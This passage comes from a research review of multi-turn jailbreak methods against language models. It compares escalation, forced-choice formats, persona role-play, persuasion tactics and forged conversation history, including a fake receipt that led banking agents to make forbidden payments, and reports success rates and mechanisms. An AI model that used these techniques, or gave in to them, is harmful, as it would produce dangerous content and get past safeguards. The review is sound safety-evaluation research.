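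| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request and makes each one slightly larger | Beforehand |
| ActorBreaker | Approaches the objective through people or things connected with it | Beforehand |

The methods that plan beforehand still reword a message when the target model refuses it. Cisco's escalation family, named after Crescendo, was the least successful on average in Cisco's tests.

Every method used the same 159 harmful objectives from HarmBench, a standard collection. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the messages for every method. The target models were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3.

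Zhang and colleagues ran each method with two budgets, both limited to five turns per conversation. The larger budget allowed up to 50 messages and roughly followed each method's published settings, so X-Teaming could try ten strategies and ActorBreaker five "actors". The smaller budget allowed ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

They also scored the replies in two ways. One used each method's usual judge, and the other counted a success only if three different judges all agreed.

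### How the ranking changes

These are the attack success rates on GPT-4o.

| Method | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | Three judges, large budget | Three judges, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
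| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first, and Chain of Attack moves from first to third. The change is larger on GPT-5. With its own judge and the large budget, Chain of Attack led with 81.1% and Crescendo came last with 24.1%. With three judges and the small budget, X-Teaming led with 25.2%, followed by Crescendo with 18.3%, and Chain of Attack had 11.3%.

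The smaller budget and the stricter scoring mainly affected different methods. ActorBreaker lost 34 points on GPT-4o when it could no longer switch to another actor, so a large part of its original score came from starting again with a new one. Foot-in-the-door lost only 7.5 points to the smaller budget but 69 to the stricter scoring, falling from 86.8% of objectives under its own judge to 17.6% when all three judges had to accept the reply.

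The judges differ partly because their instructions define success differently. Chain of Attack's judge is given a sample reply in which the model refuses and then offers some related information, and its instructions rate that reply as a successful attack. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that this judge accepted fewer than half as many foot-in-the-door attacks as foot-in-the-door's own judge did. They suspect that judges become tuned to the attacks they were designed for.

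The unanimous score also has problems. All three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes, and requiring agreement discards any real failure that one of them misses. Each method also stops as soon as its own judge reports success, so a lenient judge can end a foot-in-the-door conversation at a partial answer when a stricter one would have kept it going. Crescendo and X-Teaming used the strictest of the three judges from the start, which may help explain why their scores fell comparatively little.

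The order of the top two is uncertain as well. Crescendo scored five points higher on GPT-4o with the small budget than with the large one. Extra retries should not lower the score, so two runs of the same method can apparently differ by about that much. Crescendo's final lead over X-Teaming on GPT-4o is 12 objectives out of 159, and X-Teaming's lead on GPT-5 is 11. Either lead could be luck, though Crescendo also led on both Llama models. The 15-point gap between these two methods and the rest on GPT-4o is less likely to be luck.

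Methods with the same message limit can also use different amounts of it. Crescendo retries only after an outright refusal and never starts over, so it can make little use of 50 messages. Its score is stable across budgets because of these rules, and is therefore little guide to how well the same escalation would do if it could restart.

### Which components matter

Zhang and colleagues then tested Crescendo's components, with GPT-4o as the target and a limit of 20 messages. They replaced its way of writing messages with those of the other four methods, then did the same for rewriting and for the rule on retries. Every substitute way of writing messages lowered the success rate substantially, while the other two components had moderate effects. Because all these versions used the same judge, the result also suggests that foot-in-the-door's low score is not due only to stopping too early.

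Crescendo and X-Teaming are the only two methods that write every message after reading the previous reply, which may be why they lead. Having many strategies does not explain their lead, because Crescendo uses one fixed strategy while ActorBreaker, which generates many, ranks near the bottom. But the methods differ in more than when they write their messages, so a direct test would give Crescendo its usual instructions and make it write the whole conversation beforehand.

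The finding about components may also be specific to GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's writing with X-Teaming's rewriting and retry rules, and ran the combination on 21 models. X-Teaming moves on only when a reply scores higher than every earlier one, whereas Crescendo moves on after any reply that isn't a refusal. On GPT-4o, X-Teaming's rules raised Crescendo's success rate from 78.62% to 84.28%. The gains were much larger on Grok 4.1 Fast, from 49.69% to 81.13%, and on Qwen 3.5 Flash, from 28.30% to 65.41%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rules lowered the success rate from 30.82% to 24.53%.

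Another experiment is relevant to whether testers need a list of named strategies. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's single strategy 15 times, with more randomness in the writing, and compared it with 15 runs of X-Teaming, each using a different strategy. Crescendo reached a high total within the first few runs, while X-Teaming climbed more slowly and ended at about the same level.

So repeating one good strategy can do as well as using a pool of strategies. This strengthens the suspicion that the combined success of Nihal and colleagues' five patterns owed much to having five tries. But Crescendo's writing was already better on a single run, so this comparison is not quite the missing control. Repeating one of X-Teaming's own strategies 15 times would show more clearly what variety adds.

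MT-JailBench gives reasonable evidence that escalation works better when the attacker responds to the target model than when it follows a script. It cannot show that escalation works better than a single message, because all five methods escalate. It also doesn't separate the effect of escalation from that of role-play, since X-Teaming's plans include personas.

### Ten turns against ten fresh messages

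*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared five attack methods, including one without any conversation. Each method was tested with 200 harmful goals on six target models, for a total of 6,000 attacks with a limit of ten turns each. GPT-4o wrote the messages and GPT-5.2 judged the replies. When the same goals were sent as plain requests, the models complied fully only 3.1% of the time, so most of the failures that the stronger methods found were hidden.

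PAIR is the only method that doesn't use a conversation. It sends a message, then uses the judge's score to write a new one, which the target model receives with no memory of the last. Wang and colleagues compared it with Crescendo and with Violent Durian, a pressure method that claims authority and urgency from the first turn. The other two methods were versions of Crescendo and Violent Durian that switched between text, images and sound, but the switching did not reliably help.

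The table gives success rates averaged over the six models. The last two columns come from a smaller test with 50 goals, in which Wang and colleagues changed the model that writes the attacks.

| Method | Full compliance | Full or partial compliance | Full compliance, GPT-4o writing, 50 goals | Full compliance, DeepSeek-V3 writing, 50 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 74.8% | 92.9% | 69% | 83% |
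| Crescendo | 28.5% | 72.6% | 25% | 69% |
| Violent Durian | 27.5% | 36.2% | 25% | 40% |

PAIR's lead is the best evidence here against a general advantage for conversation. An attacker can learn from failures without the target model remembering them. Ten independent messages that each worked 13% of the time would be enough to reach PAIR's 74.8% success rate.

However, the comparison is less equal than it looks. Each of PAIR's ten messages requests the whole objective, while Crescendo deliberately starts with harmless questions. The judge also evaluated each reply on its own, so it could miss harmful content that Crescendo had drawn out across several replies. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the messages, PAIR's lead shrank from 44 points to 14. Crescendo evidently needs a more capable model to write its messages, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the writing matters most.

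Crescendo and the pressure method find the same number of failures if only full compliance counts, but Crescendo finds twice as many if partial compliance counts too. Full and partial compliance are hard to tell apart. In a sample of 140 replies, human labellers agreed with only 58% of the judge's verdicts of full compliance.

The number of turns also matters. Violent Durian had 39% of its successes within the first three turns, compared with the 30% expected if they were spread evenly over ten. Crescendo's successes accumulated steadily through the tenth turn. A short test therefore favours Violent Durian's pressure over Crescendo's escalation. Crescendo's successful runs took about six or seven turns on average, so Zhang and colleagues' five-turn limit may have lowered its success rate, unless the attacking model adjusts its pace to the turns available.

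Wang and colleagues' results also show that the better format depends on the target model, at least for Violent Durian and Crescendo. Cisco's summary could not show such reversals. On Qwen2.5-Omni, Violent Durian achieved full compliance for 72% of the goals and Crescendo for 20%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0% and 13%, and on Gemini 3 Flash, they were 9% and 27%. Each figure is based on 200 goals, so luck cannot explain a reversal of that size.

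He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, found a similar dependence when they scored single-turn and multi-turn methods with the same judge on three sets of objectives. On Qwen2.5 7B, the single-turn method AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 69% to 74% of the objectives, depending on the set, and Crescendo on 48% to 64%. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, none of the three single-turn methods exceeded 5.5%, while Crescendo reached 7% to 11% and a version of ActorBreaker 27% to 41%. A tester who used only those single-turn methods would have thought gpt-oss-20b far safer than it was.

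The number of turns made almost no difference in *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which describes an attacking model that learns by trial and error to make a tool-using agent misuse its tools. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's success rate peaked at 73.1% with one turn and a larger text allowance, and at 77.4% with up to three turns. Even with the larger allowance, the single-turn attacker's messages settled at only about 70 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Training may have let the attacker find good single messages that an untrained attacker would need a conversation to discover.

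### How much of the conversation does the work

Early turns can help an attack by making the target model more likely to comply. They can also help without affecting the model, because the attacker can use them to decide what to ask next.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested whether successful attacks needed their opening messages. They sent only the later messages, unchanged, in a new conversation and let the target model write new replies. On average, about half of the messages were enough to make the same progress. In 111 successful five-turn conversations by X-Teaming, the share was 51%. More than half of the successful two-turn conversations worked with the last message alone. *M2S* goes further and rewrites a whole conversation as one message.

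The discarded turns may still have been necessary for finding the later ones. But once the attacker has the later messages, those alone are often enough to make the target model fail. In such cases, escalation helps the attacker find a weakness but isn't needed to exploit it.

He et al. removed one earlier exchange at a time, kept the final message, and had the target model answer it again. In conversations that had ended in a harmful reply, 47.1% of the removals made the reply safe, and the rest did not change the verdict. Earlier exchanges therefore help elicit the harmful reply in many cases. They can also help prevent one, since 5.9% of the removals in conversations that had ended in a safe reply made the reply harmful.

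A target model may answer the same conversation differently on a second run, so some of He and colleagues' successes would have disappeared even with nothing removed. Their 47.1% is therefore probably too high. The same variation probably made Wei, Lee and Erichson's estimate of how much history a conversation needs too low. They looked for the shortest ending that worked, and a lucky reply to any of the endings they tried could have made it look sufficient.

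### The same intents in one message and in several

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares single messages with conversations on the same harmful intents. Its 10,389 scripted conversations cover 2,665 intents and run two to six turns each. A separate program, ADV-LLM, generated the single-turn versions. The conversations succeeded more often, and the difference grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points.

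Keeping the intents constant was not enough to isolate the effect of turns, because different models wrote the two kinds of attack. Song and colleagues also added newly written conversations to the collection only if they had succeeded against most of a group of test models, a filter that ADV-LLM's messages did not go through. Choosing the five categories with the lowest single-turn scores exaggerates the gain further, because some of those scores will have been low by chance.

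A smaller test on 50 new intents avoids most of this selection. The single-turn version here was the original request.

| Target model | One turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains are now 3 to 13 points, and conversations of more than six turns do not consistently increase them. Even these gains may not come from the turns alone, since the conversations also disguised requests that the single messages stated openly. However, the conversations followed a script, so the test will underestimate escalation if its effectiveness comes from adapting to replies.

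The scores from Song and colleagues' judges differed by more than any of these gains. On the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard (a model trained to detect unsafe content) counted 83.3% of the full collection as successful, and GPT-4o mini counted 26.6%. People who checked a sample of that model's replies agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with the GPT judge 13% of the time. Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless, so its higher agreement with people does not make it reliable.

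### One trick in the payment tests

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured attack success without a judge. In a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, people tried to persuade a banking agent, a model that could move simulated money, to break its payment rules. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each attack ran once with only the person's final message and once with the full sequence of messages. At the three levels where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, an attack counted as successful if money reached a forbidden recipient.

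| Kind of attack | Final message only | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Forged data ("JSON injection") | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
| Six other categories together | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |

In total, the full sequences produced 130 forbidden payments and the final messages produced 10. Without the forged-data category, the totals are 18 and 9. Averaging over all the attacks would show a thirteenfold advantage for conversation, even though almost all of it comes from that category.

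Nearly all of that category's successes come from one trick, in which the attacker's message contained a forged receipt written to look as if the agent had already checked and approved the recipient. Eight contest sessions produced 103 such attempts, and replaying them led to 111 forbidden payments across seven of the 14 models. This is a multi-turn failure but hardly escalation, because the forged receipt adds a false event to the conversation's history, whereas Crescendo moves towards its objective in small steps.

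Sending only the final message also removes content, including any receipt that came earlier. For this trick, the final message was tested alone in 532 runs, which equals 38 attempts on each of 14 models, presumably the attempts whose last message contained the receipt. One of those runs succeeded, compared with 111 of 1,441 for the full sequences, so the receipt's effect seems to have depended on the conversation around it.

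Uchibeke founded the company that makes the payment check tested in the same study. However, the comparison of single and multiple turns used the models without the check, and counting actual transfers leaves little room for favourable scoring. The transfer records can also be used to test the accuracy of judge models. Of the forbidden payments confirmed by the records, one judge model detected 99.1% and another 64.4%.

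The replays are seriously limited as a test of escalation because the contestants had written their messages in response to the original agent, and the 14 models received those same messages regardless of how they replied. A person adapting to each model's answers might have found more multi-turn failures in the categories where the replays produced almost none.

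## Experiments that change the form of a request and keep its content

Uchibeke's replays of single messages removed content along with the earlier turns. A more direct test of structure keeps the objective the same and changes only how the tester presents it, so the objective can't explain any change in the failure rate. Researchers have tried this by turning open questions into multiple-choice questions, rewriting conversations as single messages, and putting a small request before a larger one, but each experiment also changed something besides the form.

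### From an open question to a forced choice

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) put each of 300 harmful how-to questions to 14 models in seven formats, always as a single message. The questions were written in Chinese by annotators and then translated into English. They are divided equally among five categories, including violence, fraud and invasion of privacy, and each question comes with four possible answers, all harmful. GPT-4o judged the replies under three differently worded instructions, and people settled the disagreements.

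The table gives the average attack success rate for each format. Qwen3 8B counts twice because Chen and colleagues ran it with and without reasoning.

| Format | What the message contains | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The open question | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | The question with four harmful answers | 9.2% | 12.5% |
| 3 | The same, labelled as a multiple-choice question | 23.8% | 31.4% |
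| 4 | Also an instruction to pick the likeliest option | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| 5 | Also an instruction to give only the option, then explain it | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| 6 | Also a request for the specific process | 35.0% | 50.8% |
| 7 | Also a request for a better method, if there is one | 32.6% | 46.8% |

Most of the failures in format 5 were hidden, because the models failed on only about one open question in twenty. Failure rates varied widely between models. On the Chinese questions, DeepSeek V3.2's failure rate rose from 0% in format 1 to 72.3% in format 5, and GPT-4o's rose from 1.0% to 31.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 5.7% and GPT-5 1.7%.

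Failures become less common again when the message also asks for a specific process. The drop is 21 points in Chinese and only 5 in English, and it varies by model. Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate fell from 78.0% to 6.0% in Chinese but from 70.0% to 49.7% in English, while DeepSeek V3.2's rate stayed above 93% in English. Perhaps asking for a process makes the harm obvious again, but the experiment doesn't test that.

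All seven formats have the same speaker roles and number of turns, so this tests only answer formats. It is still relevant to conversational structure because a role-play scene or a half-finished task can also leave a model with no natural way to refuse.

### What else changed with the format

Chen and colleagues warn that their formats also differ in how strongly they instruct the model and how much detail they ask for, so the results do not isolate a single cause. The first step also adds harmful content, the four answers. The study's best evidence that form matters comes from formats 2 to 5, where the question and answers stay the same and only the instructions change, but the average in Chinese rises from 9% to 56%.

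Format 5 adds two instructions at once. When Chen and colleagues dropped the request for an explanation, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 31.0% to 30.0%. When they kept that request and removed the four answers, it fell to 8.7%. The harmful answers therefore mattered more than the explanation for GPT-4o. Other models may differ, since Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 16.0% in format 4 to 78.0% in format 5.

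Picking a harmful option and justifying it counts as a failure, but giving only its letter does not, so a model can fail largely by endorsing text that the testers wrote. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a stricter rate, which requires concrete procedures or similar detail. This rate rises just as steeply. On the Chinese questions it averages 4.7% in format 1 and 53.4% in format 5, and on the English ones 5.0% and 51.7%. The judge may still credit the model with detail already in the option. When Chen and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with harmless ones, the stricter rate on four models fell from between 27% and 71% to at most 2%, so the format alone does not make these models produce harmful material of their own.

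The cleanest change was to add a refusal as a fifth option in format 5 and keep everything else the same. On the English questions, this cut the success rate from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek V3.2, from 66.0% to 1.0% for Qwen3-Max and from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o. These results fit the idea that helpfulness and safety compete, because the added option lets a model follow its instructions and still refuse. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%, and the model chose the refusal just 2% of the time.

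A small training experiment on the same Llama model fits the other early explanation, that safety training covers too few kinds of input. Chen and colleagues trained the model on 210 harmful questions in format 5, each paired with a refusal, and 210 harmless questions in the same format. Its failure rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65% to zero, and it still answered harmless ones. In an earlier attempt without the harmless examples, the model had learned to refuse multiple-choice questions in general.

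The effect of the format also depends heavily on the questions. Chen and colleagues had three models write further sets of 300 questions in Chinese. On the set that GPT-5 wrote, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 99.7% of the time in format 5, compared with 5.7% on the human-written questions. On the same GPT-5 set, it failed 5.3% of the time when the question was open and 91.3% in format 2, which lists the answers but does not tell the model to choose one. The model-written questions may be subtler or less clearly harmful, and Chen and colleagues do not settle which. For Claude Sonnet 4, at least, the choice of questions mattered far more than any of the seven formats did on the human-written set.

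### Human conversations rewritten as one message

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced M2S, which turns a whole conversation into one message, in *One-Shot is Enough*. M2S copies the person's messages in their original order, without the model's replies, into a bulleted list, a numbered list or a piece of computer code, and asks the model to respond to each item in order. They applied it to 537 successful multi-turn attacks by people, mostly from professional red-teaming sessions.

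Ha and colleagues sent the original messages turn by turn to four models and then sent each rewritten version. GPT-4o scored the harm in each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of at least 0.25 as a success.

| Target model | Original turns | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
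| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

The 17.5-point gain that Ha and colleagues highlight comes from the last column, where the single message gets three tries and the conversation gets one. With one try each, the rewritten messages average 78.5% and the conversations 76.8%. On two other collections of multi-turn attacks, the single messages lead by about three and six points. So the same messages work roughly as well in one block as over several turns, although Llama 3 70B resisted all three single-message versions somewhat better than the conversations, and Mistral 7B resisted them less well.

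However, the single messages may lead to less severe harm. On average, 25% of the conversations received the maximum harm score, compared with 20% of the single messages. Ha and colleagues conclude that rewriting conversations as single messages makes the violations more severe, but on this measure that holds consistently only when counting just the highest-scoring of the three versions.

Rewriting the conversations as single messages also introduced lists and code, which can help an attack by themselves. Maple and colleagues found format-based attacks among the most effective. The judge saw only the final reply of each conversation but the whole answer to each rewritten message, which gave the single message more chances to be judged a successful attack. These differences could hide a modest advantage for real multi-turn conversations.

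### Accumulated context and live interaction

Accumulated context is all the text in a target model's input when it writes a reply, including its own earlier answers. Live interaction is the process that produces this text, with the tester reading each reply before deciding what to write next. A long conversation normally involves both, so if it reveals a failure, we can't tell which one mattered.

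In the notation introduced earlier, with q for the tester's messages, r for the replies and M for the target model, Ha and colleagues compared

$$r_n = M(q_n \mid q_1, r_1, \ldots, q_{n-1}, r_{n-1}) \quad \text{with} \quad r = M(q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_n).$$

Both versions of the attack use the same messages, q_1 to q_n, and nobody adapts them to the model being tested. Since the attacks still work after the rewriting, some of their effect must come from the assembled messages rather than the back-and-forth. Wei, Lee and Erichson's work with shortened conversations supports the same conclusion. But people wrote Ha and colleagues' messages while reading another model's replies, so finding messages that work may still have required live interaction.

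M2S also removes less than it seems to, because the model's earlier answers can still set a precedent within a single reply. The model answers the items in order, so when it reaches the last one, its answers to the milder ones are already part of the text it continues. Asking it to answer only the final item would show how much this matters.

Ha and colleagues name tactics that seem to need a real conversation, such as telling the model to continue from its own refusal or inventing a moral dilemma. The first is plausible, since a single message contains no refusal to continue from. But the evidence is weak. Harm scores collapsed in only one of 18 conversations with the refusal tactic and four of 77 with the dilemma, and they rose from zero to high in 13 other dilemma conversations.

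Separate turns do seem to help requests get past filters such as Llama Guard 3, which rated 66.1% of the original conversations as safe but only 57% to 59% of the single-message rewrites. Testing a product that includes a filter with only the single-message version may therefore miss failures.

### A small request before a larger one

Psychologists use the term "foot-in-the-door technique" for getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one, and the automated attack of that name borrows the idea. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique on GPT-4o mini as one of seven principles of persuasion, under the name "commitment". The two requests, which the model often refused, were to insult the user and to explain how to make a regulated anaesthetic. Each combination of principle, request, and treatment or control had 1,000 conversations,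 for a total of 28,000. Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%.

In the commitment condition, the model first complied with a milder request of the same kind. It used a gentler insult before the harsher one, or described how to make a harmless compound before the drug. Compliance with the second request rose from 18.8% to 100% for the insult and from 0.7% to 100% for the drug. Repetition can't explain the increase for the drug, since two independent tries at 0.7% would succeed at least once only 1.4% of the time.

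Meincke and colleagues used a weaker control for commitment than for most of the other principles. It was the bare request, rather than a prompt of similar length and tone. Besides a granted request, the treated conversation therefore had an extra turn, a related topic and an example of the kind of answer wanted. Any of these could have contributed to the result.

Small changes of wording could also raise GPT-4o mini's compliance just as much without an earlier turn in which it granted a smaller request. The bare drug request succeeded 0.7% of the time. The control prompt for another principle, liking, was a single message that opened with a compliment to humanity in general and asked for a favour, and it succeeded 99.9% of the time.

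Later tests found smaller effects. In a pool of 70,000 conversations that added more insults and drugs, the principles raised compliance by an average of 28 points, and commitment was still the most reliable. Meincke and colleagues also ran a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, excluding cases where the control prompt always worked or no prompt ever did. In the remaining cases, the principles raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

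*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) is the main replication, with 126,000 conversations on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models reasoned before answering, and the requests concerned six regulated substances. Persuasion raised overall compliance, full or partial, from 35.3% to 51.3%. The commitment technique, which takes two messages, raised it from 47% to 83%. A tester could instead use two messages to send the bare request in two separate conversations. At least one try would succeed at most about 72% of the time if the tries were independent, so the advantage of commitment over plain repetition could be as small as 11 points.

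Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This left room to measure a change, but we can't tell from the results whether getting a model to grant a small request first would work when it otherwise refuses every time. They also warn against ranking the principles, because so much depends on how a prompt expresses each one. In an interview for *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro said that newer models sometimes detect a persuasion tactic and then comply much less often. They responded by making some of their prompts subtler, so the average gain partly reflects prompts chosen to avoid detection.

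### Whether any earlier answer will do

One explanation of the commitment result is that any friendly exchange makes a model more willing to comply. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested this on nine newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The final request was always one of 60 questions asking for a negative opinion about a real institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. It either opened the conversation or followed one of three other requests: a harmless factual question that the model had answered, a larger version of the final request, or a large request on another topic. Both large requests were meant to be refused. Each model had 600 conversations in each of the four conditions, and a response counted as compliance only if two judges agreed.

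The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. GPT-5 mini's compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5%. For the same version of that model, Jordan reports that the commitment condition in the 2026 persuasion study raised compliance from 32.7% to 65.8%. The requests differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an extra turn alone isn't enough to raise compliance. In the persuasion study, the model's earlier answer was an example of the act later requested, whereas Jordan's factual question about airlines gave the model no precedent for criticising an airline.

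The effect of an earlier refusal also varied by model. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3% when the smaller request came first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Testers who always start a fresh conversation after a refusal may miss failures on some models, though Jordan's opinion questions are much milder than the requests in most red-teaming. On refused requests from public test collections, going from a larger request to a smaller one gave no significant gain on any model.

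Changing what the request asked for had a far larger effect. Jordan took 265 requests that models had sometimes refused, all for usable material such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them on all four tries. These requests came from the harmless and controversial parts of the collections, so the result may not extend to clearly dangerous requests. It still shows that experiments on form need to hold constant the kind of output requested as well as the topic.

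### Turns, precedents and the room to refuse

The number of turns looks like a poor explanation for multi-turn failures. If turns by themselves weakened a model's safeguards, putting the same messages into one block should have reduced the success of Ha and colleagues' attacks much more than it did, and Jordan's factual question should have helped at least some models. A turn seems to matter because of the text it adds to the conversation or what the tester learns from it.

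The most promising candidate within that text is the model's own earlier compliance with a similar request. This would explain both the commitment result and the success of the rewritten conversations, in which the model still answers the milder items first. None of these experiments tested whether the model must have written the earlier compliant reply itself. The forged receipts in the payment tests suggest that a false record can sometimes have the same effect.

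Forced answer formats need no earlier turns, and they seem to work by making refusal look like a failure to complete the task. Some conversations probably combine a forced format with earlier concessions. For example, a game or scripted role can draw small concessions from the model while giving it no way to decline within the rules. A tester who finds a failure in such a conversation could run it again with refusal allowed by the rules, and separately with the earlier concessions removed. If only the first change restores the refusal, the problem is the answer format, and a single message would probably have revealed it with less effort.

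## Role-play and assigned personas, seen from outside and inside the model

Role-play prompts were, on average, the most successful family in Cisco's tests. They usually combine a character, often one with harmful intentions, with a scene and instructions about how to answer, so their success doesn't show which part made the model fail. Researchers have tried to identify that part by removing pieces of the prompt and by measuring what a persona changes inside the model.

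Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) automated the technique early on in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. They began with a category of harm, such as disinformation campaigns, and had GPT-4 write a question for it. GPT-4 then invented characters who would gladly answer, such as an "Aggressive Propagandist", and wrote prompts to make the target model play them. This produced 1,935 replies from each of three models across 43 categories.

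With a persona, the share of harmful replies rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna-33B. These are rates per reply, so extra attempts can't explain the increase. The true rates were probably higher, because the automatic judge missed about a third of the replies that a person considered harmful.

The models are long out of date, but the comparison has a weakness that also affects later work. The persona changed the tester's request as well as the model's role. The tester asked the propagandist how someone might spread their perspective widely. Without the persona, a model can answer that question harmlessly, so a low baseline doesn't show that the model would have refused to write propaganda. Some of these failures might have appeared just as readily if the tester had asked for propaganda directly, in which case they were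 not hidden.

### Taking a role-play prompt apart

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, avoided this problem by varying only the text around the harmful request. They divided the role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario, and a suffix containing the task, rules and output instructions. They then tested all eight combinations of these parts on four small open models, with 457 requests and four versions of the prompt. The table shows how much each part raised harmful compliance, averaged over models and prompts.

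| Part added | Parts already present | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Scenario | 53.7 points |
| Scenario | Suffix | 38.4 points |
| Persona | Scenario and suffix | 12.4 points |

The suffix has the least to do with fiction. It tells the model what to produce and how, much like the forced answer formats that Chen and colleagues tested. Some failures that testers attribute to role-play may therefore come mostly from the instructions on how to answer.

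The comparison may underrate personas. Chowdhury and colleagues added the persona after the other two parts had already raised compliance, which left less room for a further rise. Their four versions also used professional settings: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and historical case analysis. A criminal or vampire persona might have had a larger effect. The scenario and the suffix also had larger effects together than separately, so no single percentage describes how much either contributes across all role-play prompts.

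### How a persona appears inside a model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties of the text or the speaker. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can record the activations or change them while the model generates text.

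Lu and colleagues used activations to study characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. They drew up a list of 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. They gave each model five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 replies per role. The questions were designed to reveal character, such as one about what the model thought of people who take credit for others' work.

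A judge model then sorted the replies by how fully the target model had adopted the role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the replies that expressed the role sufficiently to get a vector for it. They treated full and partial adoption separately, so some roles had two vectors.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction with the next most variation, and so on. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The order of the roles along it was very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was only 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, it was much closer to the middle.

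This suggested a simpler definition. Lu and colleagues took the assistant's average activations and subtracted the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\bar{h}_{i}.$$

Here R is the number of roles, and the bars mark averages over replies. The direction v is the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on it is the projection ⟨h, v⟩, which measures how far the activations h extend in that direction. A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant character.

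The axis seems to predate assistant training. Lu and colleagues gave the same role-play replies to Gemma as it was before this training, and its role vectors were almost identical. Assistant training therefore seems to have moved the model towards one end of a range of characters it had already learned from ordinary text.

They then tested 1,100 combinations of persona and question from Shah and colleagues' collection. The models gave harmful replies in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question alone. Here too, the personas added content of their own to the question. One prompt, for example, made the model an eco-extremist who promotes violence and then asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment.

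Lu and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of v to their activations as they answered. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful replies, usually without making the models refuse. The eco-extremist, for example, recommended boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism. Steering away from the assistant raised the rate of harmful replies only slightly, perhaps because the persona had already moved the models far from the assistant.

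### The same structure with an angel and a demon

A different experiment by Lu and colleagues separates structure from content better. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 roles and a question unrelated to it. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions, such as one about ransomware. The experiment paired each of 2,750 different first turns with all 440 harmful questions, so the character varied while the structure and the set of harmful questions stayed the same.

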